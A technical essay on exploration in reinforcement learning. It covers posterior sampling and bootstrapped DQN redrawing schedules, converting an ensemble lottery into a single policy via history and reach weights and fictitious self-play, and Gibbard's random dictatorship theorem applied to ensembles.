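Guo and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between a policy drawn from an up-to-date posterior and a consistent policy drawn from a slightly outdated one. They also explain why keeping the same policy often does little harm in tasks with a distant goal. From the reward for one step, the program mainly learns how the value of that step should differ from the value of the next. It can't determine the level of either value until the agent reaches the goal. The program therefore learns much of what it can from an episode at the end, when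 it is about to redraw anyway.

Bootstrapped DQN reduces the problem slightly because it keeps training during the episode. The same head stays in control, but its values can change. In principle, the head could learn from the sign and turn round. But DQN learns through small corrections over many batches, so one surprising observation is unlikely to change the head's actions in time.

Holding can be wasteful even when West and East have different goals and no evidence could refute either. After West is drawn, a gust of wind might blow the agent too far east to reach the west end. West would then keep control for the rest of the episode with nothing to gain, while East could have used the remaining steps.

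### Tasks without episodes

Some tasks never reset, so the program needs a rule for when to draw again. Redrawing at every step does less harm in these tasks than in tasks with a deadline, but it is still slow. In a corridor with ends N steps away, a random walk takes N² steps on average to reach an end, while a member that keeps control takes N. At N = 10 the random walk takes ten times as long, and the difference would be larger if something in the environment kept pushing the agent back to the middle.

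Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, suggest that many tasks have a natural interval for redrawing even if they never reset. A program running a power plant might draw a new policy once a day. If the program discounts rewards by γ per step, an interval of about 1/(1 − γ) steps is reasonable, because rewards much further away count for little. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 steps.

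Algorithms with performance guarantees usually avoid a fixed interval. If the interval is too short, the agent may never complete the best policy and so may never learn it. If it is too long, the agent keeps following policies that its data have already discredited. Each change of policy may also carry a penalty, such as the time it takes to walk from one end of the corridor to the other. With a fixed interval of 100 steps, the agent can change policy 10,000 times in a million steps, and the total penalty can grow in proportion to time. If each interval is twice as long as the one before, the agent can change policy only about 20 times in a million steps.

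No schedule helps if mistakes are permanent. In an example that Osband and Van Roy call "heaven and hell", the agent makes one choice and then stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step or in one that gives none. If it can't tell in advance which choice leads to which state, its expected regret after T steps is T/2 under any algorithm. The theorems for endless tasks therefore assume that the agent can recover from mistakes because the environment is "weakly communicating", which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

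### Letting the evidence decide

Redrawing when the agent has learned something seems sensible, but it makes the mathematics harder. The guarantee for PSRL relies on the drawn model and the true environment having the same probability distribution at the moment of the draw, so that errors in the drawn model cancel on average. If the time between draws depends on what happens during it, some errors last longer than others and may no longer cancel.

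Osband and Van Roy show this with an environment that has one state and one action and either always pays 0 or always pays 1, with equal prior probability. The program redraws once it has received a reward, or after 1,000 steps. If the true reward is 1 and the program draws the model that pays 0, a reward arrives immediately and the error lasts one step. If the true reward is 0 and the program draws the model that pays 1, no reward ever arrives and the error lasts 1,000 steps. Each case has probability 1/4, so over 1,000 steps the drawn models overstate the total reward by an expected (1,000 − 1)/4, or almost 250. Osband and Van Roy use this example to refute a step in a published proof for a variant called Lazy PSRL. They add that the theorem might still be true but should count as a conjecture.

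The same problem arises when we interpret the procedure as a random dictatorship, because members with equal chances in the draw can get unequal shares of control. If West and East each win half the draws, but West keeps control for 10 steps on average and East for 30, East chooses three quarters of the actions.

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to let evidence end an interval and still prove a guarantee. Their algorithm, Thompson Sampling with Dynamic Episodes, draws a new model as soon as either of two things happens:

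- The current interval becomes longer than the previous one. Each interval can exceed the one before it by at most one step.
- The number of times the agent has taken some action in some state becomes more than double what it was when the interval began.

The length rule sets a limit on each interval before the draw is made. The proof uses this limit, which Lazy PSRL lacked. The rule also lets plans grow longer as learning goes on. The visit rule stops the agent from relying on a model after the data behind it have become badly out of date. When the agent tries an action for the first time in some state, the count goes from zero to one and the program redraws at once, which addresses part of the drawback of holding a draw.

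With S states and A actions, the algorithm redraws at most √(2SAT · log T) times in T steps. For six states, two actions and a million steps, that is about 18,000 draws, or one every 55 steps on average. Its expected regret is at most of the order of

span × S × √(AT)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The span limits how much better off the agent can be for starting in the best state instead of the worst. As with PSRL, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

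The rule about visits works poorly in large environments. Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) point out in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* that a program may rarely visit the same state twice, so visit counts are hard to keep and possibly irrelevant. Almost every Atari screen is new, so applying the rule literally there would trigger a new draw at almost every step, even though the rule is meant to limit redrawing.

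### Redrawing by chance

Xu and colleagues replace the counts with a second random draw. Before each step, their program samples a new model with probability 1 − γ and otherwise keeps the current one. With γ = 0.99, a model stays in use for 100 steps on average. The sampled model's policy maximises return discounted by the same γ.

This choice makes the value function fit the lottery, because discounting multiplies a reward h steps after the draw by γ^h, which is also the probability that the program hasn't redrawn by then. Xu and colleagues use this to show that the undiscounted sum of rewards between two draws is an unbiased estimate of the policy's discounted return. Earlier, West overvalued a step west because its Q was computed as if West would stay in control permanently. With this discount, a value function counts only the reward that the member can expect to collect before the next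 draw, although it leaves out whatever happens under later members.

In the corridor, the rule covers the whole range between per-episode sampling and per-step mixing. After the first step, the agent continues in the same direction if the program doesn't redraw, or if it redraws and gets the same member. With two equally weighted members, this has probability γ + (1 − γ)/2, or (1 + γ)/2. If the ends are N steps away and the episode lasts N steps, the chance of reaching one is

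((1 + γ)/2)^(N−1)

| Chance of redrawing before each step | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (per-episode sampling) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 61% |
| 10% | 90% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 56% | 7.5% | practically 0 |
| 100% (per-step mixing) | 25% | 0.2% | practically 0 |

Occasional redrawing does little harm if the average time between draws is much longer than the plan. An average of ten steps is long enough for a three-step corridor but far too short for a hundred-step one. In practice, the interval is hard to choose because the necessary plan length isn't known in advance when a program explores an unfamiliar environment.

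A fixed γ leaves some average loss that never disappears, so Xu and colleagues make draws rarer over time. If the number of steps T is known in advance, they set the chance of redrawing to √(SA/T). For six states, two actions and a million steps, this gives a draw about every 290 steps. If T is unknown, the program can adjust the chance each time its running time doubles. The resulting regret bound has the same form as Ouyang and colleagues' bound, but replaces the span with a measure of how long it takes to estimate a policy's average reward.

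They tested the method on RiverSwim without the usual resets. RiverSwim is a chain of six states with a reward of 0.005 at the left end, where the agent starts, and 1 at the right end. Over 50 runs, their method performed about as well as the algorithm of Ouyang and colleagues and much better than one that simply doubles the interval after each draw. They then gave bootstrapped DQN the same random redrawing rule, with γ = 0.99, on a version in which the program receives features instead of a numbered state. Its average regret fell over time, whereas the regret of ordinary DQN, taking random actions 10% of the time, kept growing at a steady rate. The DQN experiment shows that drawing heads at random can work without episodes, but not how much the choice of interval matters, because the only comparisons were with ordinary DQN and a program that acted entirely at random.

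Under the rule of Xu and colleagues, which redraws by chance, the length of a member's time in control doesn't depend on which member it is or on what happens. Each member's expected share of the steps therefore matches its chance in the draw, but a member that the data have just refuted stays in control as long, on average, as any other. The visit rule of Ouyang and colleagues, which redraws based on evidence, can remove a member when something new turns up, so members whose policies lead to new places may lose control sooner.

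Osband and Van Roy also suggest drawing a model at every step but letting the policy change only gradually. The agent keeps a running average of its draws. At each step it multiplies the old average by γ, adds 1 − γ times the newly drawn model, and follows the best policy for the new average. With γ close to 1, the average moves slowly, so the agent can complete long plans without keeping a single draw for a fixed interval.

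An agent that follows a running average of the drawn models is no longer under a random dictatorship, because its policy may be one that no drawn model would choose. Suppose that some drawn models assign a reward of 1 to the west end and 0 to the east end, others do the reverse, and all assign 0.6 to staying in the middle. If the average weights the two groups equally, each end gets 0.5, so the agent stays in the middle even though every drawn model ranks one of the ends first.

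## Writing the lottery as a single policy

A program that samples one member per episode has to store which member it drew so that it can use the same one at every step. But for any ensemble and any weights, a single policy can produce every possible episode with exactly the same probability as the lottery, without a draw at the start, by choosing each action based on the episode so far.

The result comes from game theory. A mixed strategy draws one complete plan before the game and follows it, while a behavioural strategy draws each move during play, using probabilities set for each situation. Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy if the player has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it has seen or done. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, count two strategies as equivalent if both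 reach each state of the game with the same probability, whatever fixed strategies the other players use. For an ensemble, the members are the plans, the lottery is the mixed strategy, and the environment takes the place of the other players.

### Weighting members by the actions already taken

Let member i have weight wᵢ in the lottery, and let h be the history, meaning the states and actions of the episode so far. Let pᵢ(h) be the product of the probabilities that member i gave to the actions in h, each in the state where the agent took it. Before the first action, pᵢ is 1. The single policy takes action a with probability

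P(a | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h) / Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(h)

where the sums run over all members. Zhu and Pan (2019), in *Lecture 5*, a set of notes for a course on game theory, explain the same formula as a conditional probability: the chance that the player's plan takes action a, given that the plan has led to this point.

In the corridor, West and East start with weight 1/2 each, so the agent first goes east with probability 1/2. If it does, the weight on East becomes 1, because East gave that step probability 1 and West gave it probability 0, and the agent goes east twice more. It reaches each end half the time, as under the lottery, and only its first step is random.

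To see why this works in general, let W(h) be the sum in the denominator. The numerator is the same sum with a added to the history, so the probability of each action is the new W divided by the old W. Multiplying these ratios along an episode cancels everything except the final W, which is the sum of wᵢ times the probability that member i would have taken all of those actions. The lottery gives the episode's actions the same probability. Chance events in the environment multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

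Members that sometimes act at random work the same way. Suppose West and East each take their own direction 90% of the time. After one step east, the weights are 0.9 for East and 0.1 for West, and the agent goes east again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two steps east, East's weight is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and the next step is east with probability 0.89. The chance of three steps east is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 0.365. The lottery gives the same probability, calculated as 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³.

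For greedy heads with equal weights, the formula reduces to eliminating the heads that disagree with each action taken. If seven of ten heads would go left and three right, the agent goes left with probability 0.7. If it does, the three that would have gone right drop out for the rest of the episode. If five of the remaining seven then choose up, the agent goes up with probability 5/7. While the heads agree, none drops out and the agent has nothing to randomise, so if all ten agree on the first twenty actions, the agent can delay the draw until the twenty-first.

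The equivalence also holds in the other direction, as Heinrich and colleagues make explicit in their statement of Kuhn's theorem, so per-step mixing is also a lottery over complete plans. In the three-step corridor, a plan that may depend on the history has to cover seven situations: the start, two after one step and four after two. There are 2⁷ = 128 such plans, and per-step mixing gives each a probability of 1/128. Sixteen of them lead to the west end, which gives the familiar chance of 1/8. Per-step mixing is therefore also a random dictatorship, but it has 128 voters instead of two, and most of their plans end in the middle of the corridor.

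Without Kuhn's condition of perfect recall, a single policy may be unable to match the lottery. If an agent in the corridor cannot see which cell it is in or remember its earlier steps, a single policy must give it the same probability q of going east every time. Matching the lottery would require both q³ = 1/2 and (1 − q)³ = 1/2, but the first gives q ≈ 0.79 and the second gives q ≈ 0.21. Drawing a member at the start solves the problem because the stored name serves as a one-bit memory. Zhu and Pan illustrate imperfect recall with an absent-minded driver who comes to two junctions and cannot tell which is which.

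### Weighting members by where they go

Even a program that could store the whole history may be unable to use it. The DQN network, for example, receives only the last few screens. A simpler policy needs only the current state and the time step. It reproduces how often the lottery visits each state and takes each action there, but it doesn't reproduce the lottery's episodes.

A policy's occupancy measure is the expected number of visits it makes to each state-action pair. In an episode of fixed length, it helps to count each time step separately. Let dᵢ(s, t) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t if member i controls the whole episode. The reach-weighted policy takes action a with probability

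P(a | s, t) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s, t) πᵢ(a | s) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s, t)

so a member's influence in a state depends on how likely it is to get there. Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022), in *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, obtain this policy by dividing how often a mixture policy takes an action in a state by how often it visits that state.

We can show step by step that the single policy matches the lottery. Both start from the same state. If they give each state the same probability at step t, the formula ensures that they also take each action in that state with the same probability. The environment responds to actions in the same way under both, so the state probabilities also match at step t + 1, and so on to the end of the episode. The expected return is the sum of each step, state and action combination's probability times its reward, so it is the same under both for every member's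 reward function.

In the corridor, only East reaches cells 1 and 2, and only West reaches cells −1 and −2. The reach-weighted policy therefore moves east or west with equal probability in cell 0 and then continues in the same direction. In the version where each step subtracts 0.1 from the return, this policy gives each member the lottery's expected return of 0.2, whereas per-step mixing gave −0.4.

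The single policy may need to depend on the time step to match the lottery. Suppose an agent starts at a door in a two-step episode. One member policy goes through immediately and stays on the far side, while the other never goes through. A lottery with equal odds gets the agent through with probability 1/2. On average, the agent makes 1.5 choices at the door and chooses to go through 0.5 times, so a single policy that ignored the time step would go through with probability 1/3 each time the agent is at the door. Over two steps, that gets the agent through with probability 5/9 instead of 1/2. The exact policy goes through with probability 1/2 on the first step and 0 on the second. Mutný and colleagues treat the version without time steps as an approximation for long episodes.

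The program can calculate the history weights without a model of the environment, because they use only the probabilities that members gave to past actions. The reach weights depend on where actions lead, so the program needs either a model of the environment or recorded episodes from which to estimate them.

### Two routes through one hub

In the corridor, the agent's position shows which way it set out, so the history-weighted and reach-weighted policies are identical. The two differ when members reach the same state by different routes and then act differently.

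Suppose an agent has to cross a river by bridge or tunnel to reach a central square, the hub, and then leave for one of two exits, the harbour or the station. The Harbour member takes the bridge and then goes to the harbour, while the Station member takes the tunnel and then goes to the station. Both reach the hub on the same step, and the lottery gives each a weight of 1/2.

Under the lottery, an agent that came by the bridge always goes to the harbour. The history-weighted policy does the same, because taking the bridge puts all the weight on the Harbour member. The reach-weighted policy has no record of the crossing. Both members are certain to reach the hub, so it gives them equal weight there and picks an exit by a fair coin. Suppose the Harbour member's value function assigns 0.4 to crossing by the bridge and 0.6 to reaching the harbour. Then the paths compare as follows:

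| Path | Lottery | Reach-weighted policy | Return for the Harbour member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, harbour | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| Bridge, station | 0% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Tunnel, harbour | 0% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Tunnel, station | 50% | 25% | 0 |

Half of the reach-weighted policy's episodes follow a path that neither member would produce. The agent still uses each crossing and each exit half the time, so the Harbour member's expected return is 0.5 in both columns. The spread of that member's returns differs, because the lottery gives it a return of zero in half of all episodes and the reach-weighted policy does so in only a quarter.

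The equality depends on rewards that add up step by step. Suppose the Harbour member assigns a reward of 1 only to carrying a parcel from the bridge to the harbour. The lottery delivers the parcel half the time, but the reward-blind coin at the hub delivers it only a quarter of the time. If the state includes whether the agent is carrying the parcel, then arriving at the hub with it is a separate state that only the Harbour member reaches, and the reach-weighted policy again delivers the parcel half the time. The loss comes from omitting information from the state that the reward depends on.

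### Members consulted where they would never go

Per-step mixing keeps the weights fixed at wᵢ in every state. At the hub this makes no difference, because the reach weights are also 1/2 each, and per-step mixing produces the same four paths with probability 25% each. In cell 1 of the corridor, the reach weight on West is 0, but per-step mixing still takes its action from West half the time.

This explains why the earlier results for per-step mixing depended so much on how members break ties. The lottery and both single policies built from it always reach an end under any tie-breaking rule, because none of them uses West's choices in cells 1 and 2. In a learned ensemble, a member's choices in places it would never go may be similarly arbitrary, because its own plan doesn't depend on them.

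### Fictitious self-play

Poker programs use these weights in fictitious play, a method from 1951. Each player repeatedly works out a best response to the opponent's average strategy so far and adds it to their own average. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

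The average is a lottery over whole strategies. After 1,000 rounds it has 1,000 members, each with weight 1/1,000, and storing and running them all would be cumbersome. Heinrich and colleagues instead keep one behavioural strategy and update it with reach weights. A player's reach probability is the product of the probabilities of its own actions leading to a situation. Cards and opponents' moves affect every member equally, so they cancel out of the weights.

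Suppose the old average has weight 0.9 and a new best response has weight 0.1. With a certain hand, the old average raises 2% of the time and the new response always raises. In a situation that follows the raise, the new response's share is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.85

Per-step mixing would give the new response a share of only 0.1. The larger share is correct because most of the combined strategy's raises come from the new response, so it should get most of the weight in the decisions that follow a raise.

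Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of update in Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck. They ran each kind five times, for 400,000 rounds each time, and measured how much the resulting strategies would lose to the best possible opponents. The fixed weights gave noisy results, while every run with reach weights came much closer to equilibrium.

Fixed weights can still work for a different reason. Schulze (2023), in *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm*, averages with the same weight in every situation and proves convergence for two-player games of this kind. In round n, the weight on the new choices is about 1/n. The chance that a complete plan uses a new choice is then of order 1/n for one particular situation, but of order 1/n² for two situations together. As n grows, the update therefore behaves like a lottery that replaces one decision at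 a time in an otherwise old plan. Unlike Heinrich and colleagues' fixed-weight comparison, Schulze's algorithm usually chooses each replacement on the assumption that the player's current strategy will handle the later decisions. That assumption suits a procedure that changes little at once, but it fails for West and East, whose plans differ at every step and whose weights never shrink.

In large games, calculating the reach weights can take too long. Heinrich and colleagues show that a program can learn them implicitly by running the lottery, recording which action it took in each situation, and training a model to predict the action from the situation. A member that often reaches a situation contributes more of the records there, so the action frequencies in the data already reflect the right weights. For this to work, each member must play episodes in proportion to its probability in the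 lottery, and all members must face the same opponents.

They call the resulting method fictitious self-play. Exploitability here is the combined amount that best responses would win against the two strategies. On a version of the last betting round of Texas Hold'em, with about 10 million game states but only about 4,000 situations that a player can tell apart, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the full calculation was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. The full calculation did clearly better in six-card Leduc Hold'em.

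The same method would turn an ensemble's lottery into one network. A network trained on the current state and time step would approximate the reach-weighted policy, including its mixed paths through the hub, while one trained on the full history would approximate the lottery itself. This choice of input doesn't arise in poker, because with perfect recall a player's situation already includes everything the player has done in the hand.

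### Goals that need a mixture

So far we have started with a lottery and written it as a single policy. When the goal concerns the pattern of visits itself, searching for a single best policy can instead produce a lottery.

Mutný and colleagues consider tasks such as flying a drone over a region to learn where a species of tree grows. The drone should spread its visits over different kinds of terrain, because a tenth visit to the same place tells it little. An ordinary expected return is a weighted sum of visits, and some deterministic policy always maximises it. A measure of the remaining uncertainty is usually a curved function of the visits, and no deterministic policy need minimise it. If the function is convex, meaning that a blend of two patterns of visits never scores worse than the blend of their scores, the program can build up a mixture policy in rounds:

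1. Calculate the occupancy measure of the current mixture.
2. Give each state-action pair a reward according to how much another visit there would reduce the objective.
3. Solve this as an ordinary reinforcement-learning task, which yields a new policy.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight α, and multiply the old weights by 1 − α.

Suppose the agent in the corridor should visit both ends equally often. Let x and y be the probabilities of ending in the west and in the east, and minimise the objective (x − 1/2)² + (y − 1/2)². The first policy is West alone, which gives x = 1, y = 0 and an objective of 1/2. More visits to the west would raise the objective and visits to the east would lower it, so the new reward favours the east and the new policy is East. The best α is 1/2, which brings the objective to 0 in one round. The result is the lottery between West and East, or equivalently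 the policy that tosses a coin in cell 0 and keeps going in the chosen direction.

The two match only on average. In ten episodes, either form visits each end exactly five times with probability 252/1,024, or about 25%. Mutný and colleagues point out that repeating the draw wastes episodes on paths the agent has already covered. One remedy they test replaces the random draw with running whichever member is furthest behind its intended share. In the corridor, West and East would then take turns. This remedy worked very well in a simulated drug trial where the policies determine when to take blood samples. In grid worlds it did worse as the environment became more random, because it doesn't account for where the agent actually went. Methods that planned each episode around the earlier paths handled the randomness better.

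### Reading one's own actions as evidence

The history weights can be read as beliefs about which member is in control. After a step east, an observer who knew both policies but had not seen the draw would assign a weight of 1 to East. Whether the agent should hold a draw or redraw depends on whether it should make the same inference from its own actions.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) starts with a designer who has a set of experts, each built for a different possible environment. Each expert has a policy and predictions about what the agent will observe. The designer wants to combine the experts into one agent that does well in whichever environment is real.

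Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule draws an expert before each action, weighting each expert by its prior probability times the probabilities it gave to all past observations. An obvious alternative is to apply Bayes' rule to everything that happens, which would also multiply each weight by the probabilities the expert gave to all past actions. Ortega and Braun reject this alternative. They argue that observations carry information about the environment, but actions don't, because they come from the agent. They therefore treat each past action as an intervention, meaning something the agent set from outside, and drop it from the evidence.

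In the corridor with a single reward at one end and no clue to its location in between, both experts predict the same observations until the agent reaches an end, so the observations don't change the weights. If the agent also counts its own actions as evidence, a first step west puts all the weight on West, and the agent continues to the west end. The equation for the weights is then the same as the history-weighted formula, and the agent reproduces the lottery exactly. The Bayesian control rule doesn't count actions as evidence, so the weights stay at 1/2 and the agent draws again at every step, which is per-step mixing.

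A weight of 1 on West is correct as a belief about which member is in control, but it would be absurd as a belief about the reward, because the agent would have inferred where the reward is from its own coin toss. The two readings lead to different behaviour once the agent sees something informative. Suppose that after the step west it reads a sign that points east and is right nine times out of ten. The method that counts actions still puts all its weight on West, because no observation can raise East's weight from zero. The Bayesian control rule moves to a weight of 0.9 on East, so the agent will probably turn round.

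On slot machines, the Bayesian control rule is ordinary Thompson sampling, and *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) classes the rule's way of choosing actions as probability matching. Ortega and Braun also tested the rule on a grid of 49 squares with traps that gave small, repeatable rewards. Averaged over ten runs, it earned 0.358 per step by the end, against 0.306 for the best of three versions of a standard learning method, though it learned more slowly at first. This suggests that redrawing at every step can work on a small grid.

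Ortega and Braun prove that, for a finite set of experts and under certain conditions, the Bayesian control rule eventually behaves like the right expert. Their proof relies partly on the fact that an expert with some minimum chance of selection at every step will eventually be drawn enough times in a row to carry out a plan of any length. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes, so it is compatible with the exponential waiting times in the last section. It also requires that experts whose predictions agree wherever the right expert's policy leads choose the same actions there. Members with different goals break this condition. West and East can agree on every prediction and still have opposite goals, so no observation shifts their weights and the rule keeps mixing them step by step indefinitely.

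PSRL avoids the conflict by keeping its beliefs separate from its draw, and a single policy can do the same with two sets of weights. The belief weights describe the environment and change only with observations. The control weights determine what the agent does. They start each episode as a copy of the belief weights and change only with actions. If the agent walks west in the corridor and finds nothing, its control weight on West is 1 for the whole episode, while its belief in a western reward falls to 0 at the last step.

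## What random dictatorship guarantees and what it costs the members

A random dictatorship uses only each member's first choice and ignores how much the member prefers it to the other options. Gibbard proved that any voting rule with a few desirable properties must work this way, even though it seems wasteful.

### The theorem and its conditions

Gibbard and Satterthwaite had independently shown that a voting rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes reward a false ballot, unless it has a dictator or allows at most two outcomes. In a 1977 paper, Gibbard examined whether using chance could avoid this problem.

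Whether a voter gains from a false ballot depends on how the voter compares lotteries. Gibbard gives each voter a utility scale, which assigns a number to every alternative, and assumes that the voter prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A scheme is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever their utility scale and whatever ballots the others cast. A scheme is ex post efficient if it never adopts an alternative when every voter ranks the same other alternative above it.

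The theorem, which Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, has four conditions:

1. Every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties.
2. There are at least three alternatives.
3. The scheme is strategy-proof.
4. The scheme is ex post efficient.

Any scheme that meets all four is a random dictatorship, though the voters' fixed weights may be unequal.

A fifth condition, equal treatment, makes the draw uniform. It requires that the lottery stay the same when two voters exchange ballots. Suppose voter 1 puts x first and everyone else puts y first, so the probability of x is voter 1's weight. If voters 1 and 2 exchange ballots, the probability of x becomes voter 2's weight. Equal treatment therefore requires the two weights to be equal. The same argument applies to any pair of voters, so with n voters each has weight 1/n.

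The theorem requires a third alternative because a majority vote between two alternatives, with an odd number of voters, meets all the other conditions and has no dictator. It also assumes that a voter might submit any ranking. Members whose rewards add up step by step can't produce every ranking of policies. Random dictatorship keeps its good properties when fewer rankings are possible, but other strategy-proof rules may then have them too.

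### Why a false ballot never helps

In a random dictatorship, a ballot matters only if it comes out of the hat, and then it settles the outcome. A voter with weight p who names y instead of a true favourite x moves probability p from x to y. The voter's expected utility changes by

p × (U(y) − U(x))

which is negative because x is the favourite. Changing the lower places on the ballot has no effect.

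Gibbard also describes how every strategy-proof scheme responds when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot. The swap can move probability only between those two alternatives, and it cannot lower the probability of the one that moves up. A voter can turn a true ranking into any false one by a series of such swaps, each of which lifts a worse alternative over a better one. Each swap therefore either leaves the lottery unchanged or moves probability from the better alternative to the worse one.

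### Why the theorem needs efficiency

Random dictatorship isn't the only strategy-proof rule that treats voters equally. In another of Gibbard's examples, the community collects the ballots, draws two alternatives from a hat, and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority. If a voter prefers x to y but ranks y higher, the false ranking changes the result only when x and y are drawn and that vote is decisive. The voter then gets y instead of x and is worse off.

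This scheme is inefficient. If there are three alternatives and every voter ranks x first, the randomly drawn pair excludes x a third of the time, and the community then adopts an alternative that everyone likes less than x.

Gibbard's main theorem does not assume efficiency. It shows that every strategy-proof scheme is a lottery over two types of simpler scheme, those that depend on only one voter's ballot and those that choose between two fixed alternatives. Efficiency rules out the second type, because a scheme limited to y and z must choose one of them even when everyone prefers x.

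Efficiency also requires a scheme that uses only one voter's ballot to always adopt that voter's first choice, which makes that voter a dictator. If the scheme sometimes adopted the voter's second choice, it could do so even when all the other voters submitted the same ranking, because it ignores their ballots. It would then be adopting something that everyone ranks below their shared first choice.

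Gibbard took this as bad news because the theorem excludes more attractive schemes he had in mind, such as one that uses the ballots to find several good alternatives and then chooses among them by lot. He judged lotteries over these two types to be "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

### Equal shares in an ensemble

If the K members of an ensemble stay fixed and the draw is uniform, each member controls 1/K of the episodes on average. A member drawn with probability p gets its best possible return when it is drawn and, at worst, its lowest possible return otherwise, so its expected return has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the other members' value functions.

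Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, derives proportional shares from a different starting point. He treats each hypothesis about the environment as a voter whose weight is its probability, and asks how likely the agent is to take each voter's favourite action. Suppose that two voters with weights 0.9 and 0.1 have different favourites, and the agent takes the first voter's favourite with probability q. The ordinary weighted average of their chances is

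0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1, so the larger voter always wins. The weighted geometric average is

q^0.9 × (1 − q)^0.1

which is zero at q = 1, because it is zero whenever any voter has no chance at all. Its highest value is at q = 0.9, and that is Thompson sampling. Random dictatorship with the same weights gives the same probabilities.

Giving each member an equal share of control may not give each goal an equal share, because several members can have the same goal. If a designer adds a second copy of West to the corridor ensemble, the agent goes west two thirds of the time. Thompson sampling requires this weighting when heads disagree about facts, because the proportion of heads that favour a policy represents the probability that it is best. When members stand for different goals, whoever decides how many members each goal gets also decides its share of control. Gibbard's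 theorem doesn't cover this kind of manipulation, because it assumes a fixed list of voters.

### Efficiency in an ensemble

Ex post efficiency also carries over. The agent follows the drawn member's favourite policy, so any other policy is worse for at least that member. But efficiency here is measured by the members' own value functions. If every head wrongly assigns the highest value to a trap, the agent enters the trap whichever member is drawn, and the choice still counts as efficient.

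Ties weaken the guarantee. In the earlier example where a gust of wind puts the west end out of reach, West stays in control even though it can no longer gain anything, and it may keep East from getting a reward. Gibbard discusses a rule that avoids this waste, called serial dictatorship, in which a second voter, the "prime henchman", chooses among the dictator's favourites when the dictator is indifferent. An ensemble could draw a random order of members instead of a single member, and let the second break the first's ties. With learned values, the program would have to treat small differences as ties.

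### Strategy-proofness in an ensemble

Strategy-proofness is much less useful for an ensemble than for voters, because the heads of bootstrapped DQN have no ballots separate from their Q-values. Training moves those Q-values towards observed rewards and doesn't reward misreporting them, so there is no incentive to misreport that random dictatorship could remove.

The guarantee that no member gains by misreporting its preferences would matter if people with competing interests each submitted a member to a shared system, or if a member's training rewarded it for gaining control. Even then, the proof covers only a single draw among members with fixed preferences and fixed weights. If the program gave more weight to members that predict higher returns, a member could gain by inflating its predictions. And because all members may train on the data the drawn member collects, its actions in one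 episode can change the others' preferences in the next.

Ignoring the size of Q-values also limits the effect of training faults, even when no head is strategic. A head whose estimates are a hundred times too large because of a training fault still has only a 1/K chance of controlling the episode. If the Q-values were averaged, that head would decide almost every action. Garrabrant notes a similar benefit when hypotheses vote, since a hypothesis that predicts an enormous reward gets no extra votes.

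### The middle exit

Adding a third way out of the corridor shows the drawback of using only first choices. Suppose cell 0 has a door that the agent can take on any step to end the episode, and both members value the door at 0.8. West values the west end at 1 and the east end at 0, and East values them the other way round, so the door is each member's second choice.

Under the lottery, the agent never takes the door, because it is nobody's first choice. Each member's expected return therefore stays at 0.5. If the agent always took the door, each member would get 0.8.

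This doesn't contradict ex post efficiency. After the draw, one member has its favourite and would be worse off with the door. But before the draw, both members would expect to do better with the door, so the lottery isn't ex ante efficient. Gibbard calls a lottery ex ante efficient if no other lottery gives every voter a higher expected utility. He proves that with at least three alternatives, the only schemes that are both strategy-proof and ex ante efficient are ordinary dictatorships. For any weights that give more than one voter a chance, he constructs utilities for which everyone prefers some second choice, much like the door, to the lottery.

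The table shows whether the members could reach the door by changing their ballots. It gives the expected returns of West and East, in that order, for each pair of ballots.

| | East names the east end | East names the door |
|---|---|---|
| West names the west end | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| West names the door | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

West does better by naming the west end whatever East does, and East likewise does better by naming the east end. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both chose differently. Strategy-proofness guarantees that no member gains by departing alone from its true first choice, but East and West would both gain from a binding agreement to depart together.

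The loss grows with the number of members. If each of n members values their own favourite at 1 and everyone else's at 0, the lottery gives each member an expected value of 1/n. With ten members, all of them would prefer any compromise that each of them values at more than 0.1.

Unequal weights don't remove the problem. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, West gets 0.9 on average from the lottery and would do worse if the agent always took the door. But if the agent went west 60% of the time and took the door the other 40%, West would get 0.92 and East 0.32, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 under the lottery.

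The ex post guarantee means less over many episodes, because each episode is efficient on its own but the run as a whole almost certainly is not. In 100 episodes, the lottery might send the agent west 52 times and east 48 times, giving the members total returns of 52 and 48. The door would have given each of them 80. The chance that either end comes up more than 80 times is less than one in a billion, so both members will almost certainly do worse than they would have with the door.

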